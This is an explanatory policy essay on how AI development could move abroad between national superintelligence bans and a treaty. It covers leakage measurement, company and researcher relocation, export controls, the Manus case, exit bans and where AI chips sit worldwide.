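# Regulatory arbitrage between national AI bans and an international treaty

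## What could move abroad between a national AI ban and a treaty?

Regulatory arbitrage means moving or restructuring an activity to take advantage of weaker rules in another jurisdiction, as when shipowners register vessels under a foreign flag or companies book profits in a low-tax country. It is also a persistent worry about proposals to prohibit artificial superintelligence (ASI), which is AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Most supporters of a prohibition want it to be worldwide. But governments legislate one at a time and treaties are slow, so several proposals begin with restrictions in one or a few countries and add a treaty later.

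A national ban is a law or order that stops ASI development within one country's reach. If a country that hosts leading AI companies makes it a crime to develop ASI before any treaty exists, the ban does not bind companies in other countries. A foreign company can continue the same work, hire the engineers who lost their projects, and rent computers to their former employer. This remains possible until a treaty enters into force with enough members to be effective. The interim period runs from the first national ban until then. A party is a state that has joined the treaty or a coalition that stands in for it, and every other state is a non-party.

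Most proposals restrict frontier development as well as ASI, because nobody can tell beforehand which system would be dangerous. Frontier development means training and research that aims to produce the most capable general AI systems of the day.

### Chips, training runs and FLOP

Developers make a modern AI model in a training run. Specialised processors called AI chips process a huge amount of data and gradually adjust the model's weights, the numbers inside it, until it performs well. Leading models have hundreds of billions to trillions of weights, and training one requires data centers with thousands of chips.

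A FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, and the size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses. Chips differ in speed, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of an Nvidia H100 chip. An H100 does very roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second in training. If it manages half of that in practice, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the size at which a bill before the US Congress would apply, takes 2 × 10¹⁰ chip-seconds. That is about 630 years for one chip, or three months for about 2,500 chips. Hardware on this scale is expensive and hard to hide, which is the main reason plans for a halt set their limits in FLOP.

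The choice of what counts toward a model's total training computation affects arbitrage. Aguirre (2025), in the *Appendixes* to his essay *Keep the Future Human*, counts data preparation and fine-tuning (later, smaller rounds of training) along with the main run. When a small model learns from the output of a large one, a technique called distillation, he also counts the large model's training toward the small model's total. Without such a rule, a developer could train the large model where the law permits it and bring home a small copy that falls under the limit.

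### How long a gap each plan leaves

*A Narrow Path*, published in 2024 by the non-profit campaign group ControlAI, sets out a plan in phases. Phase 0 is a set of institutions, laws and policies for countries to adopt immediately, including a ban on AIs that improve other AIs and a licence requirement for models above a certain size. ControlAI expects these measures, if implemented correctly, to prevent anyone from developing ASI for 20 years. Phase 1 builds international institutions so that geopolitical rivalry or rogue projects do not cause the controls to collapse. If every capable country adopted Phase 0 at once, there would be almost no interim period. If one country adopts it alone, the interim lasts until the others follow or Phase 1 is in place, and the plan's summary gives no date for either. The 20-year expectation seems to depend on all capable countries acting, since one country's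 law cannot by itself stop development elsewhere.

Aguirre's Appendix B describes the beginning in more detail. The US executive branch asks all companies that are based in the US, do business there or use chips manufactured there to stop new training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP. The US also opens talks with other countries that host AI development, and indicates that it may lift its pause if they do not take similar steps. This is a conditional clause, a provision that starts, stops or relaxes a restriction depending on what other countries do. Within "(say) one year" the US requires developers to register runs above 10²⁵ FLOP and chip makers to build in controls. After that, the US, China and any other country with advanced chip manufacturing negotiate an agreement and found an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, and the agreed limits take legal force in the signatory countries.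 Appendix B gives no date for the agreement. If the international steps wait for the licensing system, the interim lasts more than a year, with no upper bound. The initial pause is only a request, and binding rules arrive with the licensing.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit research group, starts from the other end. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a full treaty for MIRI and sketched in its Appendix C six stages that could lead there:

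1. The US and China issue a joint declaration, begin to track chips and start research on verification.
2. They open secure channels, exchange confidential reports on their most consequential systems once a year, and notify each other before very large training runs.
3. They negotiate the ban on large training runs and test ways to verify it.
4. The agreement takes effect.
5. The world uses the time to work on the problems that stand in the way of safe ASI.
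6. The world puts the solutions into practice.

Scher and colleagues give no duration for any stage and call the sequence "a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation". In it, no country bans anything on its own before the agreement. Their separate list of domestic measures that governments could take today also contains no ban and mostly covers information sharing, model assessment and central coordination. There is therefore almost no gap between a national ban and the treaty, apart from the time that further countries need to join. The drawback is that frontier development continues everywhere, including in the US and China, through the first three stages.

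*Taking control* (2023), a forerunner of *A Narrow Path*, set dates for a treaty. It called for the US and the UK to cap the size of training runs immediately, and for the first country to do so to draft the treaty. A second summit would receive the draft six months after the UK AI Safety Summit of November 2023, and most of the major AI powers would sign within twelve months of the UK summit. The interim would therefore have lasted about a year at most. November 2024 passed with no cap and no treaty, and two years later there is still neither. This is little evidence of how fast states could negotiate once they wanted to, since none of them tried, but it is a reason to distrust any estimate of the interim that starts from a plan's own timetable.

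A plan that puts the national ban before the treaty stops AI development early in one country but exposes that country to arbitrage for as long as the negotiations last. MIRI's sequence avoids that exposure but gives up the early stop.

### The law in December 2026

As of early December 2026, no country is known to have enacted a ban on ASI or on frontier development, though bills are pending in two.

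In the US, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced S. 5493 on September 23, 2026, and Representative Greg Casar introduced its House counterpart, H.R. 10538, a day later. The bills went to committee, and neither has become law, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. They would permanently prohibit ASI and pause advanced AI development, which the House bill generally defines as work on systems whose training took at least 10²⁵ operations. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or deploy one not yet released. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and its safety rules. That condition doesn't refer to other countries, so the pause could end well before a treaty, or outlast one if the department was slow to form. Individuals who recklessly breach certain provisions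 could go to prison for up to 20 years. Bills that have not passed lapse when a Congress ends, and Sanders intends to reintroduce his when the new one convenes in January, as TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reported. The Trump administration opposes mandatory licensing before the release of new models.

In the UK, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, drafted by ControlAI, in September 2026. It would prohibit developing, deploying and operating ASI and let the government monitor and restrict "precursors", the resources and inputs that could contribute to building it. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 members of the two Houses asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to back it, and that the government answered that a ban was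 not the right approach. The bill is a private member's bill, a type that rarely becomes law. Parliament scheduled its second reading for November 13, but according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, it was unlikely to get much further without government support.

Both bills would also commit their governments to seek a worldwide prohibition. In the American case, this includes export controls, according to Sanders and Casar's summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. If either bill passed, the interim between the national ban and a treaty would begin that day, and its length would depend on other governments.

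The two bills prohibit different things. Sanders and Casar define ASI by ability, as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or one that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The British bill defines it by effect. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) quotes the definition as a system that can seriously damage the security of the UK because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the relevant human authorities. A very capable research system with no evident power to subvert a government might fall under the American ban but not the British one, although the British rules on precursors could still cover it.

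The limits on training differ even more. Aguirre's cap of 10²⁷ FLOP is a hundred times the American threshold. The MIRI draft sets a lower limit, forbidding runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requiring approval and monitoring between 10²² and 10²⁴. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would be legal, after registration, in a country that followed Aguirre and a crime in a country that followed the House bill. So arbitrage can arise even between two countries that both restrict frontier development, if one sets a higher limit. The limits may also diverge over time. Better algorithms let developers get more ability out of the same number of FLOP, so any limit needs regular revision, and until an international agency exists, each government revises its own.

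### What counts as leakage

Leakage is restricted work that takes place elsewhere because of the ban. Foreign work that would have happened anyway is not leakage, even if it is dangerous. Debate tends to conflate the two. Andrea Miotti, the founder of ControlAI, has argued that a national law does not stop someone from developing superintelligence elsewhere, and that only agreements between countries can deal with this, according to Mynet's Turkish news report *Yapay zekâda işler ciddileşti! “Çernobil boyutunda felaket” uyarısı geldi*. He is right about both kinds of foreign work, but they call for different remedies.

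Leakage is the increase in restricted work abroad that a national ban causes. Let H be the amount of restricted work that the ban stops at home, F₀ the amount that would take place abroad without the ban, and F₁ the amount that takes place abroad with it. Leakage is then F₁ − F₀, and the leakage rate, the share of the stopped work that reappears abroad, is (F₁ − F₀) / H.

Suppose that, without a ban, developers in the home country would carry out ten large training runs next year and foreign developers four. The ban stops all ten, and foreign developers then carry out seven. Leakage is the three additional foreign runs, or 30 percent of the runs the ban stopped. The world total falls by half, from fourteen to seven. Counting all seven foreign runs as leakage would give a rate of 70 percent and wrongly suggest that the ban had mostly moved the work abroad. It would also be a mistake to take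 a leakage rate of zero to mean that no runs happen abroad, because foreign developers would still carry out four a year, and provisions against leakage would not affect those.

The formula is hard to apply because nobody can observe F₀ once the ban exists. A foreign company that releases a much stronger model a year after the ban may have been on course to do so anyway. Its budgets and chip orders from before the ban give some idea of what it had planned, while a sudden intake of engineers from the home country suggests leakage. Some cases will remain unclear. If a foreign government doubles its AI program because it sees a chance to take first place, the extra work is leakage, even though no person, company or chip has crossed a border. Leakage can also be negative, because foreign developers who relied on research published in the home country may slow down once it stops appearing.

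Counting runs or FLOP also ignores differences between training runs. Three relocated runs that only repeat old results matter less than one that goes beyond anything the home country had reached before it stopped. For preventing ASI, a more useful measure is the lead, the number of months by which the restricted developers are ahead of the most advanced unrestricted one. Foreign work that the ban doesn't affect continues at its earlier pace and gradually closes this gap. Leakage matters mainly because it could speed up that work.

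### The routes

The most visible route is relocation, in which a company or its key staff move out of the country with the ban. This requires a host country willing to receive them and investors willing to pay for the move.

With offshore compute, a developer stays at home and remotely uses chips in another country. Engineers already work with data centers they never visit, so this may take little more than a contract with a foreign operator. Its legality depends on whether the ban covers what residents do with machines abroad.

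On the last route, foreign companies or state projects (AI development run or commissioned by a government, openly or in secret) take over work that the banned developers have dropped, without anyone leaving or renting anything. They may do it for customers, for prestige or out of fear that a third country will get there first. Only the work they take on because of the ban is leakage, and on this route it is hardest to distinguish from what they already planned to do.

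Developers can combine routes. Scher and colleagues give the example of a company in one jurisdiction that hires an employee in a second, who remotely operates chips in a third. Each government sees only part of the project, and that part may be lawful in its territory. Their draft treaty therefore makes each party responsible for the individual activities within its jurisdiction.

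## Could a company or its researchers leave the country to escape a ban?

An AI company that wants to relocate needs a host country and investors, but it must first be able to leave. *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, a 2026 post on the blog of Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety group, argues that the US executive branch could easily stop the largest American developers from moving abroad, and probably would. The post considers several motives for leaving, including government pressure and strict federal rules against catastrophic risk, so its argument also covers a ban on frontier development.

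### Why a frontier company would struggle to leave the US

The company would be moving to escape the US government's power over it. If it opened a headquarters in Toronto but still trained its models in Microsoft's American data centers, it would achieve little, because the government could order Microsoft to stop serving it. The author therefore assumes that the company must take its chips, staff, money and intellectual property with it, including its model weights.

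The president can stop AI chips from leaving the country under the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department uses to control exports of sensitive goods. The regulations already cover these chips, and the president can tighten them by executive order. A company that ships its own machines to its own building abroad is exporting them, even if it sells nothing. The US has used the same powers to restrict exports to the Chinese manufacturer Huawei.

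For controls on money and intellectual property, the author relies on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. It lets the president freeze assets and block transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest, if there is an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. Presidents have read that condition broadly, and the author expects it to cover frontier AI that leaves American control. Even a company that left all its chips behind would have to pay foreign landlords and banks, and the president could block those payments. The author doesn't think the recent ruling against President Trump's tariffs changes this, because tariffs are taxes and these measures would be outright restrictions.

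Neither power needs a vote in Congress, and people who break the rules can go to prison. Taking over the company would be harder, since a president cannot seize private property without Congress's consent.

The author is more confident about the emergency act than its text justifies. The act exempts ordinary travel and "informational materials", and in 2020 federal judges blocked Trump's restrictions on the video app TikTok partly because of the exemption for informational materials. A company could claim that model weights qualify too. That exemption doesn't cover material that the export rules control on national security grounds, so a government that wanted to keep weights in the country would do better to put them under export control first.

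To leave secretly, a company would have to coordinate hundreds or thousands of employees. Smugglers often move chips in batches of a few thousand, but a frontier company would, by one estimate, need to move millions out of data centers that the government can easily watch. Banks, shipping companies and cloud providers that helped would break the law themselves.

The remaining option is to abandon nearly everything and start again abroad. The author concedes that the law probably wouldn't stop individuals from leaving with their own money, but thinks the company would lose its competitive position unless it was already far ahead. Washington could threaten to cut off chip manufacturers from American equipment and software if they supplied the new company. Any international bank that wants to do business in the US would have to refuse it an account, which would make it hard even to pay salaries.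 If a highly capable model then appeared without a long training run, investigators would suspect that someone had taken the weights, and they could arrest the company's leaders. The engineers probably couldn't remember enough to compete with the companies that stayed.

The author expects the US government to resist a frontier company's departure even to an allied country, since the US has used sanctions to make European companies comply with its Iran policy. The author compares such a departure to Lockheed Martin announcing a move to Canada. The White House called AI dominance a "national security imperative" in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, and the Biden administration held similar views. The current administration has been lenient about selling chips abroad, but American companies profit from those sales and the government can stop them later, while it could hardly force a departed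 company to return.

### What changes when the work at home is illegal

Most of this evidence of political will comes from governments that want to lead the world in AI. A government that has banned frontier development has given up at least part of that ambition, so it cares less about the profits and military advantages of keeping the company. But if lawmakers banned the work because they think ASI could kill everyone, letting a company finish it in another country would defeat the purpose of the ban. That government would have more reason to stop the company from leaving than governments that want to lead in AI.

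Congress would pass the ban, but the president would decide whether to use export controls and emergency orders to keep companies from moving their assets abroad. Congress could pass a ban over the objections of an administration like the present one, or a later president could lose interest while the ban remained in force. In either case, companies might get their assets out because nobody stopped them. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by making the ban itself prohibit the transfer of frontier weights and large numbers of chips.

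A ban weakens the argument that founders who move abroad would lose their competitive position. Without a ban, founders who left everything behind would have to catch up with American rivals that kept their chips, weights and investors. Under a ban, those rivals would have stopped, so the founders would only need to catch up with foreign developers. If they stayed, they could not do frontier work at all. Starting again abroad is therefore more tempting under a ban than the argument implies, though it would still be difficult because chip suppliers and banks would remain afraid of the US government.

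A company that already has large data centers abroad could escape a ban more easily. The author believes that Microsoft, Amazon and Google have almost all their AI data centers in the US, but found no good estimates of where each frontier company's computing power is. Chips abroad would wear out and become obsolete within a few years, and the US could make it hard to replace them. That would ruin a business over ten years, but it might not stop a company from building ASI if that takes only a few years.

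The author gives gradual moves only a sentence, predicting a "substantial backlash" and continued dependence on American banks and cloud providers. This is the weakest part of the argument, because the predicted shock and the president's quick response both depend on an announcement that everyone notices. A company could hire its next 500 researchers in London and Zurich, and put its next data center in the Gulf, without such an announcement. The author cites a Biden-era rule that required companies to keep at least half of their computing power in the US as a sign that the government would resist, but the government has since rescinded the rule. A gradual move could also begin before the ban. S. 5493 has been before Congress since September 2026, and a worried company could build up its foreign offices in the months or years before a vote. Work moved in that period would count as leakage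 if the company moved it because it expected the ban.

The argument doesn't apply to smaller countries, because it depends on American control over chips and access to dollars, and no other government has both. If the UK passed the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill alone, it could not stop Nvidia from selling chips to a company that moved from London to San Francisco, and American banks would accept the company as a customer. Google DeepMind, the most prominent AI developer in London, already belongs to an American company, so its staff could transfer to California without changing employer. If a country in this position passed a ban without the US, much of the restricted work would probably move abroad.

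### Threats to leave and one departure

A Redwood Research author mentions that AI companies have used relocation as a bargaining chip against regulation. The best-known threat came in May 2023, while the EU was drafting its AI Act, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters in London that the company would try to comply but might cease operating in the EU if it could not. Within days he wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave. OpenAI had its headquarters and most of its staff in San Francisco, so he was threatening to withdraw a product from a market rather than move the company. A frontier company would risk far more by threatening to leave its home country.

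In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, ControlAI's Leahy and Alfour quote an article in The New Yorker about OpenAI's early days. According to the quoted passage, which rests on interviews and records from the time, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman suggested that the company could enrich itself by playing world powers, including China and Russia, against one another, perhaps in a bidding war. Leahy and Alfour treat this as a proposal to auction OpenAI and as evidence that companies would move ASI development abroad. Their reading goes beyond the passage, which is about money from governments and mentions neither a sale of the whole company nor a move. The passage does suggest that at least one founder was willing to consider deals with America's rivals when the company was small and had little to lose.

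The Chinese startup Manus went further and moved. A Chinese team founded its parent company, Butterfly Effect, in 2022, and in March 2025 the company released an agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks on its own. In June 2025 it moved its headquarters to Singapore, laid off staff in China and hired abroad, according to Sing Tao Headline's *防AI华企外流︱中国叫停美资收购Manus 两创始人禁离境* (2026), a Hong Kong news report. Six months later Meta, the American owner of Facebook, announced it was buying Manus for about $2 billion.

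In January 2026 China's commerce ministry said it would assess whether the purchase complied with the laws on export control, technology transfer and overseas investment. In March the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, summoned the founders Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao from Singapore to a meeting in Beijing. Officials questioned them and told them they could not leave the country, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing restricts Singapore-based Manus founders from leaving China*, which relied on a Financial Times report with three unnamed sources. The authorities had filed no charges. On April 27, acting under China's rules for the security review of foreign investment, the commission ordered the parties to undo the sale. Sing Tao Headline called the sale the first foreign takeover in AI that China had publicly stopped. The order alarmed founders and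 investors who had hoped to avoid interference from both Beijing and Washington by moving to Singapore, a practice Small (2026) calls "Singapore-washing" in *Meta Thought It Had a $2 Billion Deal for AI Startup Manus*.

In June, Manus was considering becoming a joint venture incorporated in China, according to The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026). By August 12, Tencent and other earlier shareholders had bought the company back from Meta, Caixin's *Manus恢复独立公司运营 腾讯等原股东向Meta购回Manus* (2026) reported. In October, Manus announced that it had raised more than $500 million from Chinese and other investors. Boursorama's *La start-up d'IA Manus lève plus de 500 millions de dollars*, an AFP report, still described the company as based in Singapore and said its founders had appeared at a product launch there in September.

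China undid the sale of Manus but apparently not its move to Singapore. Manus had been there for half a year before the authorities announced a review, and they were provoked by the sale to an American company. This supports the suspicion that a gradual departure can succeed until something draws attention to it. China's leverage was also fairly accidental. The founders returned to Beijing when summoned, and the company's affiliates were still registered in China. Had neither been true, the government would have had much less leverage. Moving would also be much harder for a frontier developer than for Manus, which sells agents and isn't known for training frontier models, so it could move without taking thousands of chips.

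China wanted to keep a valuable technology, whereas a country with a ban would want to prevent a dangerous one from being built. That country could use the same legal instruments, but China used them on two founders whom it could physically detain. The US would have similar power over executives who stayed or came back, but very little over those who had left for good.

### How many researchers matter

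Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have roughly 5,000 technical staff. They counted 2,708 names on the contributor lists of published models: 470 for OpenAI's GPT-5, 1,135 for Google's Gemini 1.5, 559 for Meta's Llama 3, and between 168 and 199 each for the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and Kimi K2. They raised the figure to 5,000 to allow for companies such as Anthropic and xAI, which don't publish enough detail. About a fifth of the listed names come from the Chinese models, and some of Google's contributors work in London, so an American ban would reach fewer people than the total.

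The group critical to frontier development is much smaller, and Scher and colleagues put it in the hundreds. Their evidence is a 2025 interview with David Luan, then head of an AI research lab at Amazon, who thought there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with a very large computing budget to develop a frontier model. That is one manager's impression, and he had a reason to think about whom he would hire rather than about the other people who could learn the job. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and Scher and colleagues estimate that millions or tens of millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI.

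If 36 people left from a critical group of 300, they would make up less than one percent of the 5,000 but 12 percent of the critical group. An official who counted only total departures could miss the larger loss.

AI researchers already move between countries. Leahy and Alfour mention several former employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta who went back to China to work for technology companies or co-found startups. They also mention Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who started the ASI company SSI "in Israel", and Yann LeCun, who left Meta to start a company in France. SSI has offices in both Palo Alto and Tel Aviv, so Sutskever's case isn't a clear example of emigration. None of these people left because of a ban, and we can't estimate from a handful of cases how many people a ban would drive out.

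Many researchers at American companies are foreign citizens who could leave by going home, and a ban could force some of them to. An engineer on an H-1B visa, the main US visa for skilled workers, generally has 60 days after losing a job to find another employer or leave the country. If a ban ended several thousand jobs in one month, US immigration rules would force some of the most knowledgeable people abroad. The government could avoid this by extending their visas.

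Most researchers would probably stay. Scher and colleagues assume that most of them want to obey the law and keep a respectable job, and many have families and houses where they are. But those who leave are likely to be the ones who disagree most strongly with the ban and would continue the work with the most conviction.

### What a few dozen people could do without chips

MIRI's Technical Governance Team warns that if even a few frontier researchers moved to a country outside the treaty, ASI programs there would gain disproportionate capability. The Redwood Research author thinks that remembered expertise is probably not enough to compete with American companies. These claims are compatible, because an expert's value depends on what the new employer already has.

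If 30 people left and could obtain only 16 H100 chips, the most that the MIRI draft would allow outside monitored facilities, they could not train a frontier model without a backer. That many chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at half their nominal speed, the chips would take about 40 years to complete a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the House bill's threshold, and four years to complete one of 10²⁴ FLOP, the MIRI draft's limit.

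A rich backer could make large training runs possible. The 2,500 chips that can finish a 10²⁵ FLOP run in three months would cost nearly $80 million at the same price, before the building, network and electricity. A wealthy individual could pay that. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP in three months needs about 250,000 chips, or nearly $8 billion, which only large companies, rich investors and governments can afford. Somebody would still have to sell them the chips. The people who left would be most useful to a country that has plenty of chips but lacks experience with very large training runs, because they could help it avoid expensive failures.

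People who left could also work on algorithms, which needs fewer chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a result that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today would take about 2.5 × 10²³ after a little more than three years, which 16 chips can do in one year. But that trend came from thousands of researchers with huge computers for their experiments, and 30 people with 16 chips would be unlikely to match it. MIRI's team thinks a state with few chips would need many years of research to cancel out the coalition's advantage this way.

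Sudden breakthroughs are the exception. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computation about sevenfold at once. Scher and colleagues admit that a search for an entirely different approach to machine intelligence might involve only a few researchers and ordinary hardware, so intelligence agencies could easily miss it. This seems the most worrying thing a small group could attempt, but it is improbable, and the group could attempt it secretly without leaving the country.

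### Watching former researchers and paying them

Article IX of the MIRI draft would have every party set up or empower an agency that stays in contact with domestic researchers in fields close to the restricted research, tells them what they may not do and penalises violations. An international body would add its own checks. US and Chinese officials could interview people who used to do restricted research, possibly with the researcher's home state present. The body could monitor where these people work, and auditors could work inside former AI companies. The version of Article IX on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds the researchers' "whereabouts" to what the body would monitor.

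A country could adopt most of these treaty provisions alone during the interim period. Watching 5,000 people is feasible for a large state, and watching the few hundred critical ones would be easy. The agency can learn through monitoring that someone has taken a job in a non-party country, but it would have no power over the new employer and would need the host government's consent to conduct interviews there. Before a treaty exists, monitoring therefore mostly serves as a warning, and it works better if the researchers have a reason to stay in touch.

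Scher and colleagues at MIRI propose that the coalition fund jobs in safer research for former AI developers, which would give them a reason to stay and make it more expensive for other states to hire them. They cite the International Science and Technology Center as evidence that incentives can complement penalties. The center grew out of an American program to secure Soviet weapons and began work in 1994. It supported former Soviet nuclear researchers in peaceful research and kept them in touch with scientists elsewhere, so that they would have less reason to sell their knowledge to states that wanted a bomb. Scher and colleagues give no figures on its effect, and its existence alone doesn't prove that it kept anyone from leaving.

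The comparison is also limited because the Soviet scientists had lost their income in an economic collapse, so modest grants made a large difference. AI researchers are among the best-paid employees in the world and have savings. Paying all 5,000 of them $500,000 a year would cost a government $2.5 billion annually. The US could afford that, but the most sought-after people could still get far more from a foreign company, and some care more about finishing the work than about money. But most would never need the program, because a former AI researcher in California has many other legal job options, which a Soviet weapons designer in a closed city did not. It would make sense to concentrate the money on the few hundred critical people and on those whose visas depend on a job.

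Scher and colleagues also mention Project Overcast, in which the US hired German rocket engineers after World War II, as a precedent for controlling researchers by paying them well. But Germany lost those engineers to a foreign state that could fund their work, and their rockets flew there. A country that bans frontier development faces the same danger, and has to outbid governments that can make its researchers a similar offer.

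### The right to leave

The most direct way to keep researchers from working abroad is to forbid them to go, and China already does this in part. In May 2026 Bloomberg reported, in a story carried by The Straits Times as *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, that authorities required leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get approval before travelling abroad. Officials chose people for their importance to the country as well as their rank. By September the requirement also covered the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). Under separate border rules that took effect on September 15, officials can now stop citizens from leaving if they break technology export or import rules in a way that endangers industrial or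 technological security, according to Associated Press' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026).

A democracy would find it hard to ban its AI researchers from leaving. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights gives everyone the right to leave any country, including their own. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which the US has ratified and China has only signed, allows restrictions that are set down in law and necessary for purposes such as national security. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the covenant, considers that a state may not stop people from leaving merely because they hold state secrets. An exit ban on everyone who has trained a large model seems to be such a case, since it would penalise people for knowledge they acquired while the work was still legal.

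Supporters of a ban can answer that the potential harm is much greater than that of most state secrets, and that the covenant's exception for national security exists for extreme cases. This might justify stopping someone whom the authorities can show to be leaving for a prohibited project, but it is a poor justification for holding thousands of people who may want to visit their parents or take a university post. Scher and colleagues concede that a government could abuse the tracking of researchers, but reply that ASI controlled by a few company leaders would be a greater threat to freedom. They suggest safeguards such as narrow powers and transparency.

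Exit bans can also push researchers to leave sooner. Bloomberg reported that the Chinese restrictions could force ambitious engineers to choose between staying home and going abroad earlier in their careers. If a country appeared to be preparing an exit ban, its best researchers would have a reason to leave before the ban took effect, and the country would lose contact with them. MIRI's team stops short of a general exit ban. It wants governments to discourage people with sensitive knowledge from travelling to "rogue states", as the US already does for employees of some important research offices, and to make clear that anyone who does prohibited research abroad risks arrest. Researchers could still move under that approach, but a government would need laws that apply to what they do abroad.

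## Could a company train its models in data centers abroad?

A company can avoid most of the obstacles to relocation by training its models abroad while its staff, offices and bank accounts stay where they are. It needs only a connection to enough chips for its training run, in a country without a ban.

### How remote training works

Engineers write the code for a training run in an office, copy it to a data center along with the training data, and start the run through software that divides the work among the chips. In each step, every chip processes its own portion of the data, and then the chips combine their results before the next step. Because of this exchange, the chips usually sit close together, connected by very fast cables. The engineers follow the run on a screen, restart it after faults, and copy the finished weights back.

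The distance between the engineers and the chips matters little. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, fills two terabytes. A one-gigabit-per-second line can transfer that in less than five hours. Training data can take up far more space, but the company has to send it only once.

A developer can also rent chips abroad instead of owning them. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing power behind AI, notes that most frontier developers do not own the chips they use. They rent them from cloud providers such as Microsoft and Oracle. In a project under construction in Abu Dhabi, for example, the Emirati company G42 will probably own the chips and OpenAI will use them. A developer that rents abroad also avoids the export controls on shipping its own chips.

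Who owns a data center also affects how easily the home government can interfere. The US government could pressure Microsoft over a data center in Norway almost as easily as over one in Iowa, but it has less power over a foreign owner.

### Where the chips are

Most AI chips are in the US. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 ended up there and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself, which leaves about 18 percent for all other countries. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) instead compares the performance of known AI supercomputers. It puts the US share at around 75 percent in March 2025 and China's at around 15 percent, which leaves about 10 percent for other countries. The Chinese figures are the least certain. In the supercomputer data, China's share doubled from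 about 20 percent in 2019 to about 40 percent in 2022 and then fell, and Pilz and colleagues suspect that gaps in their data could explain the rise. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds.

*Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (You 2026) puts the world total at around 20 million H100-equivalents in May 2026, so the 18 percent outside the US and China is about 3.6 million. It also estimates, from the power capacity OpenAI disclosed, that the company uses about 1.7 million. The chips outside the US and China therefore could not handle the work of the whole American industry, but they would be enough for one or two of its largest developers if other customers gave them up. This comparison is rough because it combines estimates made in different months by different methods.

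Pilz and colleagues point out that a supercomputer's location doesn't determine who owns it or who can use it, since many are available through cloud services. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Some of it is outside the United States, but an American ban could apply to those chips because American companies own them.

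If a smaller country such as the UK banned frontier development alone, its developers could simply rent chips in the US.

### The largest sites outside the US and China

The largest running site that Epoch AI records outside the two countries appears to be in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. Epoch's *DayOne Nusajaya* estimates that the site has held 584,000 H100-equivalents since October 2, 2026, with 473 megawatts of power for its computers and a capital cost of $17.9 billion. About half of the H100-equivalents are a projection. In April, the buildings already running held 282,000, and satellite images showed the last four buildings mostly complete. Epoch assumed it would take six months to finish those four and fill them with chips. Epoch doesn't know who owns the chips. The world's largest site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, holds 1,475,000 H100-equivalents, according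 to Epoch.

The data center operator DayOne built quickly in Johor, where it began clearing land in June 2023 and had two buildings running by the end of 2024. American companies, including Oracle, are also expanding in Malaysia (Taipei Times, 2025). On the Indonesian island of Batam, DayOne has secured about 450 megawatts of grid capacity for a new campus, according to Converge Digest. Its largest and least certain plan is a nonbinding agreement for up to 1.5 gigawatts of on-site generation and battery storage at another Malaysian data center (Oladimeji, 2026, *DayOne, TNB Plan 1.5GW Onsite Power For Selangor Data Center*).

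The Gulf's plans are larger but less advanced. Leahy and Alfour of ControlAI argue that if the US banned new data centers, American companies could build them in countries such as the United Arab Emirates or China. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, updated in November 2026, lists no chips running at the Abu Dhabi site. Epoch forecasts two buildings with 253,000 H100-equivalents in December 2026 and about 2 million by January 2028, but its latest satellite image is a year old. The 2028 forecast also looks optimistic because reported export agreements would allow only about 100,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. If those were B300s, they would add about 250,000 H100-equivalents a year, so the site would need much stronger chips or larger permits to meet the forecast. The wider campus is eventually supposed to reach 5 gigawatts, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

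The Gulf has cheap power and willing governments. BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, ranks Saudi Arabia and the UAE third and fourth among data center markets, largely for their available energy and easy land permits, but calls the region high-risk. A war involving Iran made that risk real in 2026. Epoch judged in April that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz probably wouldn't derail worldwide construction of AI data centers but could disrupt Gulf investment in AI.

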